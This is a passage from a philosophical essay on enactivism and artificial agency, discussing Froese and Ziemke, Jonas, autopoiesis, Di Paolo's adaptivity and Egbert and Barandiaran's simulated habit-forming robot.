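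4. A system can have a closed sensorimotor loop without keeping itself in existence in this way, as the torpedo and the vehicle do.
5. Therefore a system can have a closed sensorimotor loop although nothing matters to it (from 3 and 4).
6. Therefore a closed sensorimotor loop is not sufficient for intentional agency (from 1, 2 and 5).

The argument is valid. Premises 1 and 2 state what intentional agency means, and premise 4 is hard to deny. A critic of the conclusion will most likely dispute premise 3.

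Premise 3 states only what a system needs before anything can matter to it. Jonas and his followers also believe something stronger, that any system that has to keep itself going has concerns. A candle flame is a difficulty for this stronger belief. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, and it no longer exists once the burning stops, yet hardly anyone thinks a flame is concerned about anything. The further conditions that enactivists add have to deal with this case. It does not affect premise 3, which does not imply that every system that has to keep itself going has concerns.

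### Building the values in

An engineer might accept all this and propose building the missing concerns into the robot. Pfeifer's "value" principle for designing robots recommends roughly this, and many robots have components that their builders call motivations or drives.

Froese and Ziemke's main example is a robot by Domenico Parisi, who worked with simulated robots and neural networks. His *Mental Robotics* explains how a robot of this kind works. Its environment contains scattered pieces of food and water. One group of sensory units registers the location of the nearest food, and another the location of the nearest water. A third group, inside the network, encodes whether the robot's body is "hungry" or "thirsty". Simulated evolution then adjusts the connections. In the resulting robots, the hunger state suppresses the signals about water, so the robot goes to the nearest food and eats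 it. The thirst state does the reverse.

Unlike the vehicle, the robot is attracted to the same piece of food at some times and not at others, which is part of what we expect when something matters to an animal. Froese and Ziemke agree that the two inputs play a functional role in the behavior, but they think it is metaphorical at best to say that the robot wants to drink because it is thirsty. In their view, the added inputs only complicate the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands.

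Froese and Ziemke's criticism adapts Dreyfus's point that giving a system facts about relevance only gives it more meaningless facts. Parisi's robot stores no such facts, but Froese and Ziemke reply that a number on an input line has no more meaning of its own than a sentence in a database, because an outside observer provides the meaning in both cases.

This seems too strong for the hunger units, which, like the signals in Cliff's simulated hoverfly, have a role that does not depend on an observer. If someone swaps the connections of the hunger and thirst units, the robot looks for water when its body is short of food. Di Paolo's question about the vehicle is the better criticism. If the swap only lowers the score the experimenter gives the robot, the mistake matters only to the experimenter. We could let the hunger units measure the charge of a real battery, so that a robot that ignored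 them would soon stop. Jonas would answer that the stopped robot still exists. That answer relies on premise 3, so the case against built-in values is no stronger than that premise.

The robot Kismet raises the same problem but is more likely to mislead us. Cynthia Breazeal built it at MIT in the late 1990s as a head with large eyes, movable ears and a mouth. Its control program had drives, including one for company. When nobody was around, the level of this drive moved out of its target range, and Kismet looked sad and searched for a face. People who saw the sad face often came over and talked to it, which brought the drive back into range. The display therefore helped regulate the drive through a loop that included another person. But a night alone in the laboratory did Kismet no harm, and a programmer could have reversed the drive so that it looked miserable in company and content by itself.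 People respond to the face as they would to a child's, but their response is no evidence about whether the robot needs anything.

Loose language makes the mistake more likely even when the machine has no face. Froese and Ziemke cite Stan Franklin, a computer scientist, who wrote that the one overriding concern of every autonomous agent, "be it a human or a thermostat", is what to do next. They take this to be a figure of speech in the thermostat's case. The same question arises with the reward functions of learning programs, which are covered in the discussion of recent systems.

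### Dreyfus's pessimism

Dreyfus had inspired many of the researchers who gave up symbolic AI for robots, so some of them were surprised when he later called their work a failure. He criticized the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who defended embodied AI, for not giving up internal representations completely. He also criticized the whole field for having no account of how an agent directly picks up what is significant in its situation and gets better at doing so. Dreyfus thought the researchers' robots would not escape the frame problem until they had such an account.

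He thought people can do this because of their bodies and motivations. People are drawn to sit in a chair because of how human legs bend and tire. He therefore asked for a model of a body like ours, including its motivations, and despaired of anyone building one.

Froese and Ziemke accept Dreyfus's diagnosis but not his conclusion. They don't think it helps that embodied AI mostly studies creatures much simpler than people, because nobody can provide a complete model of even the simplest living body. If significance requires a complete model, Dreyfus's objection still applies. They also question whether a complete model would help, since someone who copied a bacterium molecule by molecule would still not know which of its features make sugar significant to it. They would rather find out what conditions a body has to meet for anything to be significant to it, and then build an agent that meets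 those conditions and is still simple enough to analyze. They are encouraged that the features Dreyfus emphasizes in the human brain, such as self-organization and circular causality, also occur in the simplest organisms.

This is a sensible research strategy, but it answers only part of the complaint. Dreyfus was asking about significance for beings like us, and an artificial bacterium to which sugar mattered would tell us little about why a chair or an insult matters to a person. Froese and Ziemke also admit that if the condition turns out to be metabolism, building an agent that fully meets it is impractical and perhaps impossible.

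### From one simple device to every loop

Froese and Ziemke test whether a loop is sufficient for agency by considering a single negative feedback loop, because this removes "misleading terminology and complexity". This is a good way to test the claim that a loop *as such* is not sufficient, because one clear case of a loop without agency is enough to establish it. Someone who finds it obvious that nothing matters to a thermostat can reach the conclusion without premise 3.

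Froese and Ziemke make the broader claim that the goals of "any system of this sensorimotor type" are not its own, and they include robots with learning, evolved controllers and built-in values. The thermostat example is not enough to establish this. A single neuron cannot recognize a face, but it does not follow that no network of neurons can. Seen from outside, an animal's nervous system also converts sensory signals into muscle commands by a very complicated rule. If making the rule more complex could never make a difference, the animal's brain would also have nothing to do with whether things matter to it.

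They could accept that consequence and say that concern comes from metabolism, which the brain serves. But then the argument depends on premise 3, and the simple device is only an illustration. They would also need a stronger version of premise 4, that no arrangement of sensorimotor loops, however rich, forms a system that keeps itself in existence.

Sachs gives reasons to doubt the stronger version. He thinks Jonas was right about cybernetics but wrong to conclude that circular causation can never explain purpose. In the torpedo, signals circulate through a structure that stays as the factory made it. In a cell, the parts that guide the flow of energy and matter also help to make and maintain one another, so the circular process produces the structure itself. Sachs takes this idea from a group of theoretical biologists who locate purpose in the organization of living things. If they are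 right, the cyberneticists were right to explain purpose by circular causation but chose the wrong kind.

Sachs's example is still a metabolism. But once we allow that some circles of causes can ground purposes and others cannot, we need a reason to think that sensorimotor loops are always the wrong kind. Ashby's proposal for a second feedback loop that changes the first, and the idea that a habit sustains itself through repetition, both give reasons to doubt that they are. The torpedo example does not settle whether a rich enough organization of loops would satisfy premise 3, and both ideas need a closer look before anyone can say.

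### Trying and failing

Jonas also claimed that a feedback device cannot try and fail. He has a point about the simplest vehicle. Its sensors set the speeds of its motors, but nothing inside it specifies the lamp as a target, so nothing inside it registers a miss.

A controller with an explicit set point is different. Suppose a thermostat has a setting of 20 degrees, and it is freezing outside, at 0 degrees. Each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature and the temperature outdoors, and the heater can add at most 1.6 degrees an hour. When the room reaches 16 degrees it loses exactly as much as it gains, and it gets no warmer. The controller's error is then

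set point − reading = 20 − 16 = 4

and it stays at 4 for as long as the cold lasts. The device contains a standard, it registers that it is falling short, and it keeps the heater on full because of that. If trying means working to close a gap between how things are and how they should be, and failing means not closing it, then the thermostat tries and fails. As a claim about all feedback devices, Jonas's remark is false.

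He could still say that the failure is not a failure *for* the thermostat. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20, but its sensor sits too close to the radiator and reads 20 while the rest of the room is at 16. The error is zero, so the heater idles and the owner is cold, even though the device meets its only internal standard. If the sensor were accurate, turning the dial down to 16 would also remove the error without warming the room.

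If a bacterium's receptors wrongly indicate plenty of sugar, the bacterium stays where it is and starves. Its metabolism needs sugar whatever the receptors register, so its signals can be wrong by a standard that does not depend on them. The thermostat has no such standard apart from its owner's wishes. I think this difference expresses Jonas's point better than the remark about trying does. It also gives premise 3 some support, since the bacterium's standard comes from the activity that keeps it alive.

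### From precarious existence to meaning

It does not fully support premise 3. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that a precarious metabolism does not logically entail a meaningful perspective. They think that this way of existing has the right characteristics, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

Judged this way, the claim has much in its favor. It separates bacteria and dogs from thermostats, as most people would, and it uses a feature that biologists can investigate. Its weakness is the comparison behind it. Froese and Ziemke assume that living things have a meaningful perspective, then ask what robots lack. But a dog differs from a torpedo in many ways. It grew from a single cell, descends from a long line of survivors, and contains vastly more feedback processes. The comparison does not establish which of these differences gives the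 dog its perspective.

Jonas also appealed to our experience of being alive. He imagined an observer with perfect knowledge of physics but no body, who could follow every particle in an animal and never notice that it was one individual with an interest in continuing. Jonas thought we notice because we are living bodies ourselves. In his phrase, "life can only be known by life". According to Sachs, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object that this reads something we know about ourselves into all living things, which a science should avoid. Sachs agrees that enactivism as a scientific program should do without Jonas's appeal to experience, and offers the biologists' account of organization instead. But he allows in a note that this account may identify only the kind of causal circle purpose rests on, without explaining how purpose arises from processes that have none.

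Goals that don't serve survival also make premise 3 less certain. People on hunger strike pursue goals that threaten their survival, and those goals are as much their own as any. An enactivist can say that only a creature that can die could develop such goals. But suppose a dog acquired a body that never wore out and needed no food. Like the torpedo, it would then exist whether or not it did anything. If it still ran to the door when its owner came home, it would be strange to say that the owner no longer mattered to it. One reply is that the dog's concerns date from when it could still starve, which turns premise 3 into a claim about an agent's history. Another is that something in the dog, perhaps the patterns of activity in its brain, still has to keep itself going, which means that metabolism is not the only thing that can ground a concern. Froese and Ziemke leave that possibility open.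 If it is real, a machine without a metabolism could also meet premise 3.

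## What enactivists add: self-production and active regulation

Enactivists had to describe what living things do more precisely than Jonas did, because a candle flame, like an organism, must stay active to exist. They took self-production from theoretical biology. Ezequiel Di Paolo later added active regulation because he found that self-production alone explained too little.

### How a cell makes itself

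The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, in the early 1970s. They used it for the minimal organization of a living thing, and their standard example was a single cell. Reactions inside the cell build the molecules it consists of, including the enzymes that drive those reactions and the fatty molecules of the membrane. The membrane lets nutrients in and waste out but stops the reacting molecules from drifting apart, which would end the reactions. The reactions in turn replace the membrane's molecules as it decays.

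Froese and Ziemke use a general definition from Varela's later work. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components, and these components continuously regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A car factory does not qualify, because the cars it produces do not build or repair the factory. Evan Thompson, quoted in *An enactive account of placebo effects*, writes that a cell "continually re-creates the difference between itself and everything else". Because a cell makes its own boundary, it is a better candidate for the owner of a goal than the agent in the sensorimotor loop equations, whose boundary a modeler could draw wherever it was convenient.

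Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless" and thought that aims belong only to an observer's description (García-Valdecasas, 2021, *On the naturalisation of teleology*). Varela later changed his mind, and in an article with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after his death, he argued that organisms have purposes of their own.

Weber and Varela were returning to an idea of Immanuel Kant's. In 1790 Kant called an organism a natural purpose, meaning a thing that is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree produces other trees of its kind, builds its own substance as it grows, and has parts, such as leaves and trunk, that keep one another alive. Kant set two criteria for a natural purpose. Its parts must exist for the sake of one another and of the whole, and they must also produce one another. A watch meets only the first, because its parts don't produce one another. Kant doubted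 that science could explain a natural purpose, which García-Valdecasas attributes to his reliance on Newton's mechanics as the standard of explanation. Thompson thinks that autopoiesis, together with the modern study of self-organizing systems, provides the explanation Kant could not give.

### Closure and precariousness

By the late 1970s other writers were calling social institutions autopoietic, and Varela complained that they "confuse autopoiesis with autonomy". He proposed a broader concept, organizational closure, that is not limited to chemical systems. A system is organizationally closed if its processes depend on one another for their generation and together form a recognizable unit. Varela applied this concept to the immune system, the nervous system and whole animals. Researchers still disagree about whether multicellular animals are themselves autopoietic.

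In a closed network, the processes produce one another, which requires more than mutual influence. Two pendulum clocks on one beam, for example, affect each other's swing, but either would keep ticking without the other.

Froese and Ziemke call a system constitutively autonomous if it keeps generating its own identity in this way under precarious conditions. The word "constitutively" distinguishes this from the usual sense in robotics, where an autonomous machine is one that copes with its surroundings without much help. Conditions are precarious if the system's processes would run down without each other's support. For example, a cell's enzymes break down and its membrane leaks, so the cell lasts only as long as it replaces them.

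*Irruption Theory* (Froese, 2023) summarizes more recent enactive work in which precariousness also involves a conflict between two needs. A cell has to be open to its surroundings to get matter and energy, but also closed to them, because it would dissolve if everything could pass through. It cannot fully satisfy both needs at once, so it has to keep adjusting the balance.

These concepts do not clearly exclude the candle flame. The flame's heat turns wax into vapor, the burning vapor produces heat, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Each process would stop without the others, and together they form an identifiable whole. The flame fails the stricter test of autopoiesis because it builds neither a membrane nor its own wick. But an enactivist who extends autonomy beyond chemistry needs a criterion other than the missing membrane to separate the flame from living things, since a nervous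 system does not have that kind of boundary either.

### Why self-production is too coarse

Di Paolo identified a related weakness in 2005, in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. A system is either autopoietic or not. A well-fed cell and a cell one minute from starvation both produce themselves, so the definition of autopoiesis does not rank their situations. Its only norm is that anything short of destruction is acceptable, and it gives no basis for calling even destruction bad for the cell, because the cell no longer exists afterwards. The definition therefore does not capture the differences in an animal's world between things that are slightly unpleasant, things worth some effort and things the animal must avoid at once.

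Thompson (2012) points out that chemists have made simple systems that produce themselves through autocatalysis, in which a reaction's product speeds up the reaction, but that these systems do not interact with their surroundings in the flexible way organisms do. Thompson concludes that autopoiesis is necessary for life but not sufficient.

Di Paolo began from the fact that even the simplest autopoietic system tolerates some disturbance. The states it can survive form its viability set, and the edge of that set is its viability boundary. The boundary can move. For example, a cell that has lost some of its membrane may not survive heat it could have survived before.

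A system that only tolerates disturbance is robust but not adaptive. Di Paolo defines adaptivity as a system's capacity, in some circumstances, to regulate its own states and its relation to the environment when it is near the boundary of viability. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that lead towards the boundary from changes that lead away from it, and slows or reverses the dangerous ones before they carry it across. Biologists also call a polar bear's white fur an adaptation, meaning that evolution favored it, but the fur is not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense because it does not detect or correct anything.

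### Two cells and a falling food supply

The difference between tolerating a threat and responding to it is easier to see with numbers, which are invented here. Two cells both produce themselves, and each dies if its internal store of nutrient, *N*, falls to 20 units. Every minute

change in *N* = uptake − use

Both cells start with 60 units, and each uses 5 a minute. The water around them has become poor, so each takes up only 3, and *N* falls by 2 a minute.

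The tolerant cell carries on as before, behaving the same way whether it has 58 units or 22. It has 40 units to spare, so it lasts 20 minutes and survives only if the water improves in that time.

The adaptive cell swims whenever its store is at or below 40 units and still falling. The store reaches 40 after ten minutes. Swimming uses an extra unit a minute, so *N* now falls by 3 a minute. Four minutes later the cell has 28 units left and arrives in richer water, where it takes up 8 units a minute. Its store starts to rise, so it stops swimming and gains 3 units a minute. By minute 20, when the tolerant cell dies, the adaptive cell has 46 units.

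The adaptive cell has 34 units of nutrient in its store at both minute 12 and minute 16. It swims at minute 12, when the store is falling, and stays where it is at minute 16, when the store is rising. It treats the same amount of nutrient differently depending on whether things are getting worse or better, as Di Paolo's definition requires. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for this evaluation of circumstances by how they affect the system's own survival.

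Someone could object that the poor water is bad for the tolerant cell too, since the water is killing it. An observer can rank the cell's situations by how close each one is to the fatal limit. Di Paolo and two colleagues later defined value in roughly this way, as the extent to which a situation affects the viability of a precarious, self-sustaining process. The all-or-nothing argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about the cell's perspective. Although the poor water harms the tolerant cell, nothing in the cell marks the water as something to avoid.

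Another worry is that detecting a tendency sounds like representing it, and many enactivists hoped to do without representations. Froese and Ziemke reply that the system only has to monitor its own internal effort and needs no independent access to the outside world. The adaptive cell's detector could be very simple. For example, a metabolic product might normally block the swimming motor, which would start when the product ran short.

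Froese also notes that some computer models produce adaptive behavior through their dynamics alone, without a separate process that monitors danger. But if dynamics alone are enough for adaptivity, it is hard to say why a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is not adaptive. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno argue that regulation needs its own mechanism, distinct from the metabolic processes it monitors and corrects. This stricter requirement excludes both the marble and the candle flame. Like the tolerant cell, the flame has no mechanism for slowing down or finding more fuel, and it burns at much the same rate until the wax runs out.

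### Two requirements for an artificial agent

Froese and Ziemke turn these ideas into two requirements. Constitutive autonomy is necessary for intrinsic teleology, because it gives a system a goal that no one else set, namely to continue existing. Adaptivity is necessary for sense-making, because it lets the system treat some situations as better than others. They also hold that sense-making requires constitutive autonomy. A thermostat would not qualify, because it regulates temperature within limits its owner set.

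This puts Froese and Ziemke between two older positions. Maturana and Varela had equated living with cognition, while Bourgine and Stewart used their example of a robot on a table to separate the two entirely. Michel Bitbol and Pier Luigi Luisi took a similar middle view, in which minimal cognition needs both a self-made identity and dynamic interaction with the environment.

For people who build artificial systems, the requirements become design principles. The principle based on constitutive autonomy requires that a system be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI, because it rules out the usual methods. An engineer who assembles a robot has already decided what the robot is. Simulated evolution has the same problem, since someone has to specify the individuals before a program can select among them. The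 builder would instead have to set up conditions in which an agent forms by itself and then behaves in the desired way.

Enactivists expect a practical benefit if artificial agents can be made autopoietic, or self-producing. An ordinary regulator maintains the variable it controls but not itself, so a thermostat keeps a room warm only until its own wiring fails. An autopoietic system regulates its whole organization, including the parts that do the regulating.

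The principle includes the phrase "at some level of description" because a system may look self-generating when we describe one set of processes but not another. This seems to reintroduce dependence on the observer. Froese and Ziemke could answer that an observer chooses which processes to examine, but not whether those processes produce one another. That answer is reasonable for a cell, where the membrane helps us choose, but they admit that nobody yet knows how to identify a self-generating unit in more abstract patterns of behavior.

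The principle based on adaptivity requires a system to actively regulate its sensorimotor interaction in relation to a viability constraint. Froese and Ziemke deliberately leave the constraint open, so a researcher may impose it from outside to study regulation separately. This is consistent with their earlier criticism of Bourgine and Stewart for leaving the same term vague, because they do not claim that a system with an imposed constraint makes sense of anything.

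They also believe that the two principles help with the frame problem. A self-producing system never has to search a list of meaningless facts for the relevant ones, because its needs determine what affects it. This is true of a bacterium, but a bacterium has few options. David Kirsh, an early critic of Brooks, argued that the same failure may need different remedies in different situations. In the invented example, the adaptive cell's store might fall because the water is poor or because the channels in its membrane are blocked, and swimming helps only in the first case. Adaptivity lets the cell detect that something is wrong, but a more complex creature also needs to find out what to do about it.

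Froese and Ziemke classify systems by whether they constitute themselves and by how they interact with their surroundings:

| | Minimal interaction | Sensorimotor interaction | Regulated sensorimotor interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not self-constituting** | Type Ia: expert systems | Type Ib: Brooks's robots | Type Ic: simulated robots that adjust their own connections after a disturbance |
| **Self-constituting** | Type IIa: a model of a cell that repairs its membrane | Type IIb: a simulated cell that moves towards higher concentrations of the substance it is made from | Type IIc: no artificial example by 2009 |

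Braitenberg's vehicle belongs with Brooks's robots. The columns are idealized, since every system interacts with its surroundings to some degree. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola* comes close to Type IIa because its surroundings supply what it needs and hardly change, so it has little to regulate. Moving right along the top row never leads to the bottom one. A robot can become much better at regulating its behavior without beginning to produce itself. The later discussion of models covers attempts to build systems for the bottom row.

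### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a more general test in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent must have individuality, which means that its own activity sets it apart from its surroundings, without an observer having to pick it out. It must have normativity, so that its activity can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. There must also be an interactional asymmetry, which means that although agent and environment always affect each other, the agent, unlike a leaf in the wind, at least sometimes modulates the exchange.

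A muscle spasm shows why asymmetry is not enough without normativity. The movement comes from the person's own body, but the person is not trying to do anything, so the spasm can neither succeed nor fail. Braitenberg's vehicle arguably meets the asymmetry condition, since it steers itself and so controls how much light it receives, but it lacks individuality and, by the enactivists' standards, norms of its own. *E. coli* meets all three conditions, because it produces itself, can swim the wrong way by the standard of its own metabolism, and changes how often it tumbles.

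Individuality corresponds roughly to constitutive autonomy, and adaptivity covers much of the other two conditions. None of the three mentions metabolism by name, which leaves room for norms that come from self-sustaining habits. Asymmetry also matters in a dispute about the free energy principle, which describes organisms as keeping the surprise in their sensory input low. Some critics say a system could do this without meeting the asymmetry condition. *The Problem of Meaning*, which defends using the principle to model autonomy and adaptivity, treats the incompatibility as unproven.

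### Whether the two requirements are enough

Froese and Ziemke say explicitly that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for intentional agency but that they do not claim the two are sufficient. They expect research on emotion, goals and social life to add further requirements. Yet they also adapt from Thompson a series of five steps from life to mind:

1. Life is constitutive autonomy plus adaptivity.
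2. Constitutive autonomy entails the emergence of an identity.
3. The emergence of an adaptive identity entails the emergence of a world.
4. The emergence of an adaptive identity and its world is sense-making.
5. Sense-making is cognition.

If the steps are right, any system that meets both requirements has cognition. Froese and Ziemke describe the steps as a hypothesis about the natural roots of intentionality and quote Di Paolo's remark that autopoiesis "suffices for generating a natural purpose". A system that meets both requirements would then have its own purpose and a world that matters to it. If intentional agency is acting for one's own goals in such a world, the system seems to have it.

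One possibility is that the five steps lead to cognition, and agency also requires acting through a sensorimotor loop. A bacterium might save itself without moving, just by switching on its enzymes for digesting lactose, so it could be adaptive without such a loop. This reading would explain why the design principle for adaptivity mentions sensorimotor interaction although Di Paolo's definition does not. It also fits the claim that a loop is necessary but not sufficient. However, it implies that a motionless cell can have cognition, which van Duijn and his colleagues would deny.

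Alternatively, Froese and Ziemke may mean something more demanding by intentional agency, such as pursuing a goal that is absent or weighing one goal against another. Bacteria would then probably not be intentional agents either. But in that case the lack of intentional agency would no longer distinguish robots from living things in general, and their complaint about embodied AI was based on that contrast. The first reading fits the rest of their argument better. It also implies that a machine that met both design principles would count as an agent, since it would have a regulated sensorimotor loop as well.

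### Whether staying in existence creates norms

According to Froese, some critics think the enactive account of norms is too thin, because a norm based on self-production does not obviously explain why anyone cares about other people. Others make the opposite complaint, that it reads human experience into bacteria. García-Valdecasas raises the more basic objection that self-maintenance does not by itself give a system purposes or norms.

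García-Valdecasas argues that autocatalysis already has the defining features of autopoiesis, although nobody thinks such a reaction has a purpose. An enactivist can reply that a reaction in an open beaker makes no boundary and so is not a distinct unit. But the simple systems Thompson mentions do make themselves into distinct units, and they too seem to lack purposes. Appealing to adaptivity does not fully answer this objection, since Di Paolo holds that autopoiesis is enough for a natural purpose and that adaptivity is needed only for sense-making. A safer claim is that a system has purposes only if it is both autopoietic and adaptive.

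García-Valdecasas also argues that self-organizing systems tend to use up the conditions that sustain them as fast as they can. The hotter a candle flame burns, for example, the sooner its wax is gone. A purposeful system would have to work for its own benefit, and he does not think that theories of self-production identify a beneficiary. He prefers teleodynamics, in which several self-organizing processes depend on one another because each restrains the others' tendency to run down. Unlike the flame, though, the adaptive cell acts to restore the supply it lives on. It is also not clear that mutual restraint identifies a beneficiary any better than mutual production does.

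Moreno and Matteo Mossio defend the opposite view. They hold that an organism's activity helps to maintain the conditions for its own existence, so what it does partly explains why it exists. This is also supposed to give us norms. In a formula quoted in *The ‘Is’ and the ‘Ought’ of the Animal Organism*, a system must behave in a specific way because "otherwise it would cease to exist".

The word "must" in this formula states a condition for continued existence, which is not enough to establish a norm. A stone arch must keep its keystone or it will collapse, but this doesn't mean that the keystone ought to stay in place. A norm also has to allow for failure, and if a system can fail only by ceasing to exist, there is no system left that has failed.

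Adaptivity improves the argument. Suppose the adaptive cell's swimming motor jams at minute 10. The cell lives for another ten minutes, during which the motor is not doing what the rest of the cell depends on it to do. We can identify the fault before the cell dies and without asking what anyone wants from the cell. This is roughly the sense in which a doctor says a kidney is failing.

One can accept all of this and still deny that the jam is bad *for the cell*, which was the position of the original autopoietic theory. *Living systems* describes that theory as a strict naturalism, in which natural processes have no goals and follow no standard of good or bad, and contrasts it with the "existentialist" attitude that enactivists inherited from Jonas. The biology supports talk of proper functioning and malfunction, but to get from there to concern, enactivists still need premise 3's link between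 self-maintenance and mattering.

### Whether meaning makes a difference to behavior

*The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (Froese and Taguchi, 2019) agrees that things are meaningful to living beings because those beings exist precariously as adaptive, self-producing individuals, but objects that enactivism has not shown how meaning could affect what they do. If an organism's physical state already determines its behavior, meaning seems to have no further effect.

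A chemist who knew the concentrations and how the adaptive cell's motor works could predict exactly when the cell would swim. Also knowing that the poor water is bad for the cell would not change the prediction.

In his 2023 paper, Froese applies the objection to the enactive theory of value. Many robot designers put value in a component that signals to the rest of the system what is good. Enactivists instead treat value as a constraint that the whole organism places on all its processes. Froese thinks this only moves the difficulty to a higher level, since in both cases the effects come from a physical property that we can describe without mentioning value.

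A simple reply is that the temperature of a pan of water affects whether an egg cooks, even though the motion of the molecules accounts for everything that happens, because temperature is a feature of that motion. Likewise, if something's mattering to a cell is a feature of how the cell maintains and regulates itself, then its mattering makes a difference whenever the cell's organization does.

Froese would say that this preserves the influence of the organization but not of the motivation "as such", and that enactivists wanted a person's own perspective to play a real part in what the person does. For a bacterium, it is hard to see what else there is to preserve. The demand is more plausible for a thirsty person who feels that the thirst itself made them get up, but then it concerns conscious experience, which is a separate question from whether a system has goals.

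Froese and Taguchi's own solution is to revise the concept of nature, so that physics does not fully determine what happens at the scale of living things. Froese developed this into irruption theory, which *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction* summarizes in three axioms:

1. An agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the material basis of its behavior.
2. It is impossible to measure how they do so.
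3. The material basis does not fully determine the behavior.

The theory predicts that the more an agent's motivation is involved in an activity, the less predictable the underlying bodily processes are. Researchers can estimate this unpredictability as entropy, a measure of how varied and irregular a signal is. Froese cites findings that link action, thought and consciousness with higher entropy in the brain. Closer To Truth's *Froese's Irruption Theory* describes a more recent version, in which acting adds entropy and perceiving reduces it.

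These findings are weak evidence for the theory. A busy brain might produce more irregular signals because it is handling more varied information. The two explanations would be hard to tell apart by experiment, since the second axiom rules out observing how a motivation has its effect. It is also unclear why unpredictability should help an agent get what it wants, because a thirsty animal needs to move towards water, not just less predictably. Froese answers with computer models in which bursts of arbitrary change help a network of neurons reorganize itself into an adaptive state. But the program generates these changes, so they help without coming from anyone's motivation.

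## Whether self-sustaining habits could take the place of metabolism

In 2003, Di Paolo argued that an animal's need to survive explains only part of what it does. The animal has to eat, drink and avoid injury, but many ways of living meet those needs. Suppose a fox can reach a stream by two equally short and safe paths. If it always takes the left path, and hesitates when a fallen tree forces it onto the right one, its need for water does not explain the preference.

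Di Paolo's own example comes from Ivo Kohler, an Austrian psychologist whose volunteers wore distorting goggles for weeks. In one pair, the left half of each lens was blue and the right half yellow, so the world looked bluish when the wearers looked left and yellowish when they looked right. After some weeks the tints faded. When the wearers took the goggles off, they saw yellow when they looked left and blue when they looked right, because their vision had come to cancel a different color for each direction of gaze.

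People adapt both to goggles that turn the image upside down, which make it dangerous to cross a road, and to goggles that tint it blue, which don't threaten their lives. Di Paolo concluded that the adaptation preserved an established way of seeing and moving rather than the wearers' lives. He therefore proposed that a robot that isn't alive could still have concerns if it had a way of life to conserve.

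Survival may explain why people have the capacity to adapt, since eyes that discount a constant tint could have helped our ancestors find ripe fruit. But it doesn't explain why a particular wearer's vision settles into one pattern and later has to unlearn it, just as the fox's ancestry doesn't explain its preference for the left path.

### How a habit keeps itself going

Barandiaran developed the proposal in a 2017 paper and, with Di Paolo and Thomas Buhrmann, in the book *Sensorimotor Life* (also 2017). He and his colleagues returned to an older idea of habit as a pattern of activity that grows stronger with exercise. Psychologists had since come to think of a habit as a response that a stimulus reliably triggers. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025) compares a habit to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. Practice strengthens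 the brain connections and muscles that a movement uses, and people often rearrange their surroundings to suit what they usually do. Barandiaran's 2017 paper describes a habit as "both the cause and the consequence of its own enactment" (quoted in *Coenhabiting Interpersonal Inter-Identities in Recurrent Social Interaction*), which is close to Kant's definition of a natural purpose.

A pattern that lasts only if it recurs has a minimal standard of good and bad, since some events help it recur and others prevent it. *Sensorimotor Life*, quoted in *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint*, expresses this by saying that a habit "calls" for its exercise. The word is a metaphor for the observable tendency of people and animals to use a habitual way of reaching a goal over an equally effective alternative.

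Barandiaran and Rama write that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject". They think an agent needs many habits that depend on one another. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, use bouncing a basketball to explain the theory. The player pushes the ball down, gets ready for its return and receives it, and each of these coordinations leaves the hand and the ball in the state that the next one needs. Together they form a sensorimotor scheme. Schemes support or inhibit other schemes in the same way. If the player injures a wrist, the dribbling stops, and the evening practice and the friendships that depend on it may end too. The injury is then bad by a standard that comes from the player's way of life, even if it doesn't threaten the player's survival.

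Barandiaran and his colleagues call this kind of organization sensorimotor autonomy. Patterns of behavior form an organizationally closed network, as chemical reactions do in a cell. Woolford and Egbert add that what preserves the network of habits may be irrelevant to the body's survival, or may even work against it.

### A simulated robot that forms habits

In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) set out to show that such habits can form in a simple robot. They took the idea from trails in a field, where each walker flattens the grass and so makes the next walker more likely to follow the same path.

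In the model, the robot's state is a list of numbers, one for each sensor and motor, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The possible lists make up its sensorimotor space, and its behavior traces a path through that space. As the robot moves, the program leaves nodes along the path wherever existing nodes are sparse. A node records a position *p*, which is the robot's state at that moment, and a velocity *v*, which is how the state was changing. It also has a weight *w*, which starts at zero and then changes by this rule:

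change in *w* per unit of time = −1 + 10*d*

*d* = 2 / (1 + exp(1000*r*²))

Here *r* is the distance between the node and the robot's current state. If the robot is exactly at the node, *d* is 1 and the weight rises by 9 per unit of time. If *r* is more than about 0.054, the weight falls. A node therefore keeps its weight only if the robot spends at least a tenth of its time there, or correspondingly longer nearby.

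The nodes steer the robot according to a weighted average:

change in motors = Σ ω*d*(*v* + *a*) / Σ ω*d*

ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025*w*))

The function ω turns a node's weight into an influence between 0 and 2. A new node has an influence of 1, which drops to about 0.15 if the robot stays away for 1,000 units of time. The velocity *v* makes the robot repeat what it did before in that state, and *a* pulls it sideways towards the node, back to familiar states. Only the motor parts of *v* and *a* affect the robot's movement, because the robot cannot set its own sensor readings. A node starts to steer the robot 10 units of time after the program creates it, because otherwise the robot would mostly follow the record of what it had just done.

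Egbert and Barandiaran first tested a robot that moved along a line with a lamp on it. For 20 units of time they forced it back and forth on one side of the lamp, then let the nodes control it. The robot kept swinging at about the same distance and speed. When they put it back at its starting point, it soon returned to the same movement.

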